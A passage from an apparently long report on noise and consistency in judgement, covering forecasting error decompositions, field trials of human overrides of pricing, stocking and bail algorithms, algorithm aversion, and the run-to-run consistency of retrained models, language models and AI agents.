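| Knows nothing about the tosses | always 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Knows the result of the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | always 0.36 | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0 or 0.5 | 0.250 |

The forecaster who knows the first toss and the one misled by an unrelated toss vary their forecasts by exactly the same amount. The first forecaster's variation follows the outcome and reduces the error, while the second's is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome and increases the error.

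For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine a hidden quantity Z*, with a variance of 1, that adds up everything relevant to the event. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression, Z, of this quantity. Then

- bias = average of Z − average of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

Nobody can observe Z or Z*, but researchers can estimate all three parts from forecasts and outcomes on many questions. The method assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew how noisy they were, they would forecast more cautiously, and the noise would look like a lack of information.

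Satopää and colleagues applied the method to a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people estimated the probability of events such as Serbia becoming an official candidate for membership of the European Union. The main analysis uses their forecasts from 30 days before each question closed. One comparison covers 140 questions answered both by untrained individuals and by "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers from earlier years, who worked in teams:

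| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |

Superforecasters knew more than other forecasters, but about half of their advantage in accuracy came from making less noisy forecasts. The organisers had selected them for consistently good scores, which very noisy forecasters could not have achieved, so the comparison does not show that teamwork would make other people's forecasts equally consistent.

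A randomised part of the tournament gives better evidence about causes. Some people received training in probability meant to correct biases such as ignoring how often similar events happen. Among people who worked alone, the training cut error by 6.2% through lower noise and by only 0.8% through lower bias, and it added no information.

Satopää and colleagues estimated how much of forecasters' error came from bias, noise and missing information by calculating how much accuracy would improve if each were fixed. The gain from fixing one depends on which others have already been fixed, so they averaged the gain over all six possible orders. In six comparisons between groups, noise accounted for 49% to 56% of the less accurate group's error, bias for 17% to 35%, and missing information for 15% to 27%.

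Satopää and colleagues define noise more broadly than a noise audit does. They include any random variation unrelated to the outcome, and they also count overconfidence as noise, because random errors tend to push forecasts too far towards 0 or 1. Their statistical model may also classify some systematic errors as noise if it describes forecasters imperfectly.

Noise in this sense can even be shared by all forecasters. Suppose one false rumour makes them all overestimate the chance of a war, and another makes them all underestimate the chance of an election upset. Across many questions such errors look random, so they count as noise under this method. But the forecasters agree on each question, so a noise audit would not detect the errors and averaging their forecasts would not remove them.

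Averaging different people's forecasts improves accuracy, so at least some of the noise must differ between people. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), by the same researchers, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. More complicated ways of combining forecasts, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and made better use of information.

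## Whether overriding a model improves its decisions

An override can add a fact that the model lacked, but it also brings back some of the operator's inconsistency. Field experiments can measure the net effect by randomly choosing which overrides to apply and which to ignore. The results range from a clear loss to a clear gain, depending partly on whether the organisation lets operators change a final decision, a price or only a number that the model uses.

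### Vetoes on removing a product

An American retailer of replacement car parts uses a tool that flags products for removal from a store when they sell too poorly to justify their shelf space. The retailer's buyers, called merchants, could veto a removal and vetoed more than half. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested whether the vetoes increased profit. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the other 85%. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

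Over the 12-month trial, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% on new products in their growth stage, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). They lowered it on mature and declining products, which were the vast majority. A new part has no sales history for the tool to use, but a merchant can ask the manufacturer about it. While a car is under warranty, dealers repair it with parts bought from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers see demand before the retailer does. Interviews confirmed that merchants and suppliers often discuss this early demand, although the trial did not test whether these conversations caused the gain.

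A veto is a crude way to use such knowledge, because a merchant who expects a part to sell slightly better than the tool predicts can only keep it or remove it. The merchants also reviewed only products that the tool recommended removing, so the trial does not show whether they could have spotted poor sellers that the tool missed.

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that managers at a car-parts retailer overrode 48% of a model's stocking recommendations in one product category. About four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. Managers did better on new products and on those with volatile demand.

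Some of the mistakes came from pressure rather than poor forecasting. Independent owners, who ran some of the stores, worried more about cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model for these stores, they stocked less than it recommended 37% of the time, compared with 7% for the company's own stores. They often turned down products that would probably have sold.

### Changes to the forecast

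*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) examines a spare-parts chain where merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average when they could do so than when the algorithm worked without human intervention.

An adjustment has to be worth more than the noise it adds. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's change to it, so that the new error is ε + η. Kesavan and colleagues write its variance as

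var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The covariance is negative if merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and reduce those that are too high. But the variance falls only if the covariance is below −½ var(η), so adjustments in the right direction can still increase the variance if they are too large. For example, if a forecast is 5 units too low and the merchant raises it by 12, it ends up 7 units too high. In the trial, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065. The adjustments therefore reduced the variance by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770, but they hardly changed the bias.

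The 20% of products with the highest gross profit in the previous year produced 97% of the extra profit from merchants' adjustments. For products between the 20th and 40th percentiles, adjustments reduced profit. Among established products, merchants adjusted about 80% of the forecasts for both high and low earners. If they had adjusted only the top 30% of products, the total gain would have been about 7% larger for much less work, although this cut-off was chosen after the results were known.

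Forecast accuracy and profit did not always rise together. Adjustments cut the average squared error by about 60% for new products but barely changed it for established ones. Among the established products, accuracy seems to have improved for high earners and worsened for low earners. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average error but not in profit, which depended far more on the high earners.

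Several differences between the two trials could explain their opposite results. In the first, merchants judged only products that the tool had flagged for removal, most of which were mature or declining. The second also covered decisions to add products to stores, and its gains came mainly from high-earning products, which a tool for removing poor sellers would seldom flag. The merchants' judgement improved results for new products in both trials, but these made up only 3% of the products in the second, where results also improved for established high-earning products.

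The form of the override may also matter. A veto replaces the tool's decision, whereas a changed forecast still goes through the algorithm's calculation. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves a related result in simplified models, that human random error makes it better to ask people how much to adjust a forecast than to ask them for a complete one. For example, a merchant who knows that a chain of garages is about to open nearby only has to estimate the extra sales to suggest an adjustment. A complete forecast would also require estimating ordinary sales, which adds another source of error. However, neither trial gave merchants both powers over the same products, so it is unclear how much the form of the override contributed.

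### Discounts at Zalando

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Each category manager follows one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and can override the algorithm, but only to lower the price. Managers may notice a fashion trend that is not yet in the data, but they choose one discount for all countries. If a jacket needs 40% off to sell in Spain, it also gets 40% off in Finland, where 20% might have been enough.

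Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two trials in which Zalando randomly blocked some of these overrides. Before the first, they ranked the overrides by the difference in profit margin that the company's forecasts predicted between the manager's price and the algorithm's. To limit the commercial risk, they included only the half that ranked worst. The second trial included overrides of all kinds. Its results below are for products whose prices managers tried to change:

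| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the trial | 32,897 | about 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Overrides blocked | Only those predicted to be poor | All |
| Effect on price | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant effect |

The 237% applies only to products with overrides in the worst half, not to Zalando's total profit. Part of that group would have lost money if the overrides had gone ahead. In the second trial, managers' overrides affected only about 7% of product-country combinations, and blocking them had no significant effect on revenue or profit across the whole assortment.

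The average in the second trial combined good and bad overrides. Huelden and colleagues split the overrides by predicted quality and found that blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase profit, as in the first trial, but this time the effect was not statistically significant. Zalando would therefore probably do better to block only the overrides it predicts will be poor than to block all or none.

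The company's own forecasts can identify good overrides even though the algorithm uses the same forecasts to set prices. Huelden and colleagues think this is because the algorithm has safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Sometimes the forecasts support a larger discount than the limits allow. If a manager independently proposes such a discount, the company has a better reason to exceed the limit. On this account, the manager contributes a second opinion as well as new facts.

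This method of ranking would miss some of the best overrides. For example, a manager may know that a celebrity has just made a coat unfashionable. If the forecasts do not reflect this, a large discount may rank as a mistake, and the rule will block it. The trials were also too short to show what happened to the clothes that did not sell at the higher prices. If Zalando later had to clear them at a loss, the long-term benefit of blocking discounts would be smaller.

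### Final orders at Alibaba

Alibaba's buyers used to receive recommendations from algorithms and could ignore them. *AI vs. human buyers* (2023) describes a new system, used for some products, in which buyers cannot override the algorithm's orders. These products ran out less often than those managed by human buyers, even though Alibaba held less stock of them.

The main test ran from August 2020 to November 2021 at Tmall Mart, Alibaba's online store for consumer goods. According to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, human buyers placed larger orders during the pandemic but still ran out more often. When every retailer wants more stock, a larger order takes longer to arrive, and the supplier may deliver less of it. The more advanced of the two algorithms estimated these effects. For example, it might predict that doubling an order would lengthen the delivery time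 by 30% and cut the share delivered by 20%.

For goods with daily sales of $10 million, the researchers estimated that the simpler algorithm could add $19 million a year to profit (about 0.5% of annual sales) and the more advanced one $31 million (about 0.8%). The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing overrides, because the system also used new algorithms. Some of the gain may have come from better recommendations that buyers would have accepted anyway.

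Alibaba automated only some orders. Algorithms were best for slow-moving goods such as toilet brushes, which take up buyers' time but contribute little to daily sales. Buyers then had 70% fewer products to manage and could concentrate on the best sellers. People still dealt with suppliers and coordinated promotions with marketing staff. A later version of the system, described by Columbia Business School, manages more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

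### Bail judges and missing outcomes

It is hard to tell whether judges improve on an algorithm, because a court cannot observe whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial. A retailer avoids this problem when it keeps a part in some stores to learn whether it sells. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) addresses the problem for judges.

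The 2023 working-paper version covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The law required judges to release most defendants while minimising pretrial misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. A simple points system recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Angelova and colleagues found that judges released 54% of the defendants the system recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

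Evaluating the algorithm requires knowing how often the people it would release would misbehave, but those outcomes are missing for the people judges detained. Using only the released defendants could make the algorithm look too good. If judges had sensibly detained the most dangerous of the defendants with low scores, the ones they released would be safer than low-scoring defendants as a whole.

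Angelova and colleagues used differences between judges to fill the gap:

1. They took all defendants with a risk score at or below a certain cut-off. The court's shifts assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so each judge's defendants in this group should have been about equally risky.
2. For each judge, they compared the share of this group released with the misconduct rate among those released. They drew a line through the results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of the group and have misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 13.5%. The line then gives 14% for the whole group.
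3. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at many different release rates.
4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A strict judge therefore could not look more skilled than a lenient one just by detaining more people.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues solved the problem differently in a 2018 study of bail in New York. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm choose which of them to detain. If lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 80, the algorithm detains the ten it considers riskiest out of the 90, and the researchers compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judges released. The lenient judges released everyone in the algorithm's group, so all the outcomes are known. The method does not need to extend a line, but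 it can only test an algorithm that makes lenient decisions stricter, not one that releases people whom the lenient judges detained.

In the mid-Atlantic city, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although this figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

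Judges can do worse than chance if they detain the wrong people. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% misbehaved, but only an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have misbehaved. The 9% figure is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% estimate would change it by six points.

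The conclusion depends on the almost random assignment of judges. Without it, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. A more cautious version of the method, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best case for the judges beyond that, still puts the share at 87% or more. The result also held when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

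Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the recorded facts similarly, but they seem to have differed in how they used other information. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded facts, much as Bowman had modelled factory managers. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions. The worse judges had a misconduct rate 3.5 points above the algorithm's, compared with about 0.7 points for the model of their decisions. Replacing these judges with the model would have removed about four-fifths of the excess misconduct.

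The worse judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, even though neither was a strong sign of risk. Their release rate for other defendants was also 5.6 percentage points lower in the four shifts after they heard an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The better judges showed no such reaction. In a survey described in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more on drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

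These judges had little chance to gather private information. They usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant any questions. Judges who hear more from defendants and lawyers might do better. But Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a test hired worse employees, and most doctors' departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification.

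### Why people reject a model's advice

Some overrides come from distrust rather than from information the model lacks. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people chose whether to rely on a model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. Anyone who works with a model for long enough will see it make mistakes, even if it is very good.

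*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants had not first seen the algorithm fail, which may explain why the result differs from studies in which people rejected algorithms.

In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. Managers reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from a system labelled as AI than to equally poor forecasts from a traditional model. The researchers think this is because people expect more from AI and are more disappointed when it fails. But the managers generally adjusted the forecasts in the right direction, and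 made smaller changes as the system improved.

People may also overestimate their own judgement. In an experiment summarised in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, telling managers how well they had done at choosing whom to hire raised the share who left the choice to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. At the clothing chain Zara, managers were more likely to depart from recommended clearance prices when they had too many to check, according to the business school IESE. After Zara made its feedback on revenue easier to interpret, the managers who had most often overridden the system began to follow it more.

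Organisations should not treat fewer overrides as a success in itself. The better bail judges overrode the algorithm as often as the worse ones, so pressing all judges to comply would also have prevented good overrides. People may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) suggests that recommendations can reduce the consequences a judge faces for a mistake.

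### Making overrides more selective

Even people who trust a model may use their private information badly. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit they call *naive advice weighting*, in which people combine their own forecast with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they know something the algorithm does not. Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100, a shop manager predicts 160, and the manager always takes the average, 130. That average is 30 too low if the manager knows about a festival that will add 60 sales, and 30 too high if the manager is only guessing and the algorithm is right.

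In an online experiment with 20 products, this habit increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants learned which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, so they could see whether it had already accounted for what they knew. This reduced error by 25%. In a third experiment, participants were encouraged to change the algorithm's forecast only on the basis of private information, which reduced error by 34%.

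In a field experiment on loan applications, also summarised in the special issue, evaluators and an algorithm did better together than either did alone. This held in all four versions, which differed in how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The benefit was larger when evaluators used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a cue to override it.

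An organisation could also restrict overrides to the cases or people with the best record. The car-parts trials suggest letting merchants intervene on new products, and the later trial also supports intervention on high earners. Zalando can rank each override before it takes effect. Choosing the right people is harder. In the bail study, a judge's performance in the first half of the cases helped predict performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance, but the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. Experience, political affiliation and legal training did not help identify them. The only useful background characteristic was a career in law enforcement, as former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

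## How consistent the models are

Following a model's recommendations removes an operator's inconsistency only if the model is consistent. Fixed formulas, retrained models and language models differ widely in consistency. The consistency of language models also varies widely from one task to another.

### Fixed formulas

A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, but people often supply the inputs. If a formula adds up weighted facts, and the errors in those facts are independent, then

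output noise² = w₁² × (noise in fact 1)² + w₂² × (noise in fact 2)² + …

where each w is the weight on a fact. Bridge inspectors' ratings in FHWA's test had a noise of about 0.79 points. Suppose a formula allotted $10,000 of repair money for every point below the top rating. It would turn the inspectors' disagreement into about $7,900 of noise per bridge part, although the formula itself never varies.

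Models are more consistent when their inputs are measured than when they are judged. All but one of the Swedish nurses got a green vital-signs score for the patient in question, even though they disagreed on the final colour. The software project leaders had to judge the inputs to their formal model, which removed only about 40% of the squared noise in their estimates. Cut-offs can also magnify small differences. If a score adds two points for a pulse above 110, two nurses who count 109 and 111 may give the same patient different colours.

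### Retrained models

Many organisations retrain their models as new cases come in. Retraining can change the decision on an individual case even if average accuracy stays the same. For example, two versions of a model that each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right could make the same ten mistakes and agree on every case, or have no mistakes in common and disagree on 20.

Equally accurate models can give different decisions on the same case because several rules often fit the data about equally well. Suppose that income and savings usually rise together among loan applicants. A rule based mainly on income will then predict repayment about as well as one based mainly on savings. But an applicant with a high income and no savings gets a loan under the first rule and a refusal under the second. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give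 conflicting accounts of the same event. A slightly different sample of past loans can change which rule fits best. Some machine-learning methods also start from random numbers or go through the cases in a random order, so retraining on identical data can produce a different model.

Even very similar rules give different decisions near a cut-off. The totals from the two rules for adding up test scores correlated at 0.98. If those totals follow a bell curve and the organisation accepts the top half of candidates, the rules still give opposite decisions on about 6% of all candidates.

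Models that perform about equally well on one set of cases can also diverge on another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted sets of almost equally accurate models to individual judges' decisions. The models fitted to one judge's decisions did reasonably well on that judge's cases, but their performance varied widely on another judge's.

An organisation can detect such changes by running the old and new versions on the same recent cases and counting the decisions that differ. This is a noise audit that compares two versions of a model instead of two operators. Retraining is meant to pick up new patterns, so some of the changes may be improvements, and the organisation also needs to check which version was right. Averaging several retrained models, as a random forest does with its trees, makes each decision depend less on any single fit.

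### Why language models vary

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score, z, for every possible next token. The software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens.

T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the most probable token. Suppose a model is about to write either "approve" or "refuse", with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. The chance of "approve" rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, so random sampling no longer causes variation.

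Answers can still differ at temperature zero because computers round numbers, so the result depends on the order of addition. A machine that kept only three digits would still have 100 after adding 0.4 to 100 twice, but would get 101 if it added the two 0.4s together first. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain that the calculation can change with the number of requests a server is handling at once. The differences are tiny and change the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But this happens many times in a long answer, and once one token changes, everything the model writes afterwards builds on different text.

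This effect varies in size between models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used four Claude and Gemini models at temperature zero to judge other models' answers. The instability of their verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reached about 40% on close calls.

Inconsistent results sometimes come from the software that runs the model. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), models extracted facts from technical datasheets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 checks in every repeat, while Qwen3.6-27B passed 23, 19 and 15. The researchers traced the problem to a known conflict between the serving software and Qwen's reasoning mode. With reasoning switched off, Qwen passed 25, 24 and 24.

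The model behind a name can also change. When Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026, requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanity's First Exam*. An organisation that missed the announcement would have been using a different model without knowing it. *GardenBench* (2026) is a set of tests that costs less than $50 to run, so researchers can give a model the same prompts every day and check for drift. A company could do the same with a few dozen of its own cases.

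### Prices, orders and medical priorities

Several studies have found less variation in language models than in people. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) gave two classic business problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran 40 copies of each model and assigned each copy the age, gender and field of study of a participant in earlier experiments.

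The first problem was a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The seller can set a reserve price. If the second bid is lower than the reserve, the winner pays the reserve, and if every bid is lower, nothing sells. Each seller set a reserve price between 0 and 100 in 60 rounds:

| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
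|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |

The second was the newsvendor problem. A seller orders newspapers before knowing the day's demand, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 300, and cannot return unsold copies. The best order is 300 × (price − cost) / price, which is 225 for a paper that costs 3 and sells for 12. The models' orders stayed close to the best quantity, while people's varied considerably from round to round.

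These standard deviations pool different sellers, rounds and numbers of bidders, so they reflect more than noise. A seller who deliberately asked for more when there were more bidders would have a larger standard deviation without being inconsistent. Three complete repeats of each experiment give better evidence of run-to-run consistency, and their results correlated at more than 0.99. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference.

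In the auction, the models were also more biased than the people. The best reserve price in theory is about 42 or 63, depending on which of two patterns the bidders' valuations follow, regardless of the number of bidders. People set reserve prices that were too low on average, and every model's average was even lower. The mean squared error around the optimum of 42 is about 760 for people, 420 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 820 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's total error was therefore larger than the people's, although its standard deviation was half theirs. It still earned slightly more than they did, because a low reserve price rarely prevents a sale.

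Language models also varied less than physicians in their ratings of preventive care. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 137 physicians had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to discuss services such as cancer screening with two hypothetical patients. The researchers gave the survey to GPT-5 mini, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, each posing as 137 different physicians. The typical standard deviation was 0.40 to 0.55 for the models and 0.77 to 1.39 for the physicians, depending on the patient and the length of the visit. But where physicians disagreed about advice on matters such as diet and exercise, 38% of them gave it priority, compared with 9% of the simulated physicians.

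Agreement between models can also hide a reasonable minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and a panel of models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, and 0.36 among the examiners. On some answers, the examiners split between two readings of the grading rules, and none of the 26 models in the wider panel reproduced the minority reading.

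### One model or several

Most of these studies compare many runs of one model with many people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) points out that the runs vary around one fixed judgement, whereas people also differ in how they interpret the question. In this report's terms, the runs have only occasion noise, while the people also have level noise and pattern noise.

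This is still a fair comparison for an organisation, because customers of an insurer with 50 underwriters face all three kinds of noise, while customers of one that uses a single model with one set of instructions face only the model's occasion noise. The advantage shrinks if each branch chooses its own model. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, had three models grade the same answers. The standard deviation between models was two to four times that across ten runs of one model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time at a temperature of 1, but with each other 76% of the time. Earlier studies of people who judged chatbot answers reported agreement of 66% and 81%.

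A model can also give the same answer each time it is asked a question and still answer related questions inconsistently, which repeating the question would not reveal. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) asked experts and language models to assess people for disability benefits. Neither group showed a significant relationship between their ratings of a person's functioning and their decisions on whether to grant the benefits.

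### Hard legal questions

Language models look much less consistent when the law does not clearly favour either side. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US appeals that had divided the three judges two to one. They summarised the facts and each side's best arguments, and asked each model 20 times which side should win, at temperature zero. A question counted as unstable if the 20 answers were not all the same:

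| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

This flip rate is a strict test because it is based on many runs. A model that gave its usual answer 97% of the time on every question would appear unstable on about 46% of them. On many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini, only one or two answers differed from the usual one, though even a rare reversal matters to the party who loses because of it.

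A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. The questions that produced unstable answers were mostly different for each model, with correlations of only 0.12 to 0.18. The models' answers matched each other 70% to 79% of the time, more often than they matched the courts' decisions.

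A larger number of repeats gave similar results. In a study that National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 each performed legal tasks 1,000 times, with settings chosen to maximise consistency. An answer counted as consistent if its meaning matched, whatever the wording:

| Task | Complex version | Simpler version |
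|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying the law to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding and citing authorities | Below 26% | 21–75% |

For the complex tasks, both the reasoning and the conclusion had to match. A model that always reached the same conclusion through different reasoning would score badly, so the 17% to 61% range probably understates how often the conclusions agreed.

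Other experiments found models more consistent than judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Depending on the version, the precedent either supported the conviction or required its reversal. The defendant was either remorseful or defiant, which had no legal relevance. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges tended to favour the remorseful defendant.

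Posner and Saran later compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a problem about which state's law applied. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made mistakes, while GPT-5 applied the rules with complete consistency and no errors. Posner does not think this makes it a better judge. Law students also follow rules more strictly than judges do, and few people would want students to replace them.

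### Agents that carry out tasks

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a series of actions, such as checking a booking and issuing a refund. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents based on 14 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents attempted 165 research tasks from a test called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. They tried each task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it.

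Rabanser and colleagues used twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money
- robustness: whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, failed tools and changed data formats
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm this does.

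For a task with a success rate of p over the five runs, they define outcome consistency as

1 − (sample variance of the outcomes) / [p(1 − p)].

Since each run either succeeds or fails, this measure gives a task full marks if all five runs have the same outcome, even if they all fail, and no credit otherwise. The average over all tasks is therefore close to the share of tasks whose outcome never changed between runs.

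Across models released over 18 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which combines the first three groups, improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the more open-ended research tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, an update from the same project, reports that reliability still lagged behind accuracy after 24 months.

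Consistency may lag partly because of how the study measured it. An agent that used to fail a task five times out of five and now succeeds three times has improved, but its outcome consistency on that task falls from the maximum score to zero. Consistency should catch up once the agent succeeds almost every time.

Some later results fit this explanation. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), OpenAI's Luna and its stronger Sol model each tried three times to find the causes of each system failure. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. But the share solved in some attempts and not others was much lower, at 7% or 8% with Sol compared with 32% to 36% with Luna.

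Results still vary considerably on harder tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), newer models made five attempts at each difficult programming task. The average standard deviation within a task was 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Fable 5.1 varied most within tasks, yet its overall score was the most stable of any model because the variations cancelled out, just as a retrained model's average can stay steady while individual results change a lot.

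### Simple questions for late-2026 models

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four questions. Within a group, the questions use the same logic but differ in details such as names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated the chance that a random selection of those answers would all be right:

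| Model | One answer | Four answers to one question | Four answers to each question in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

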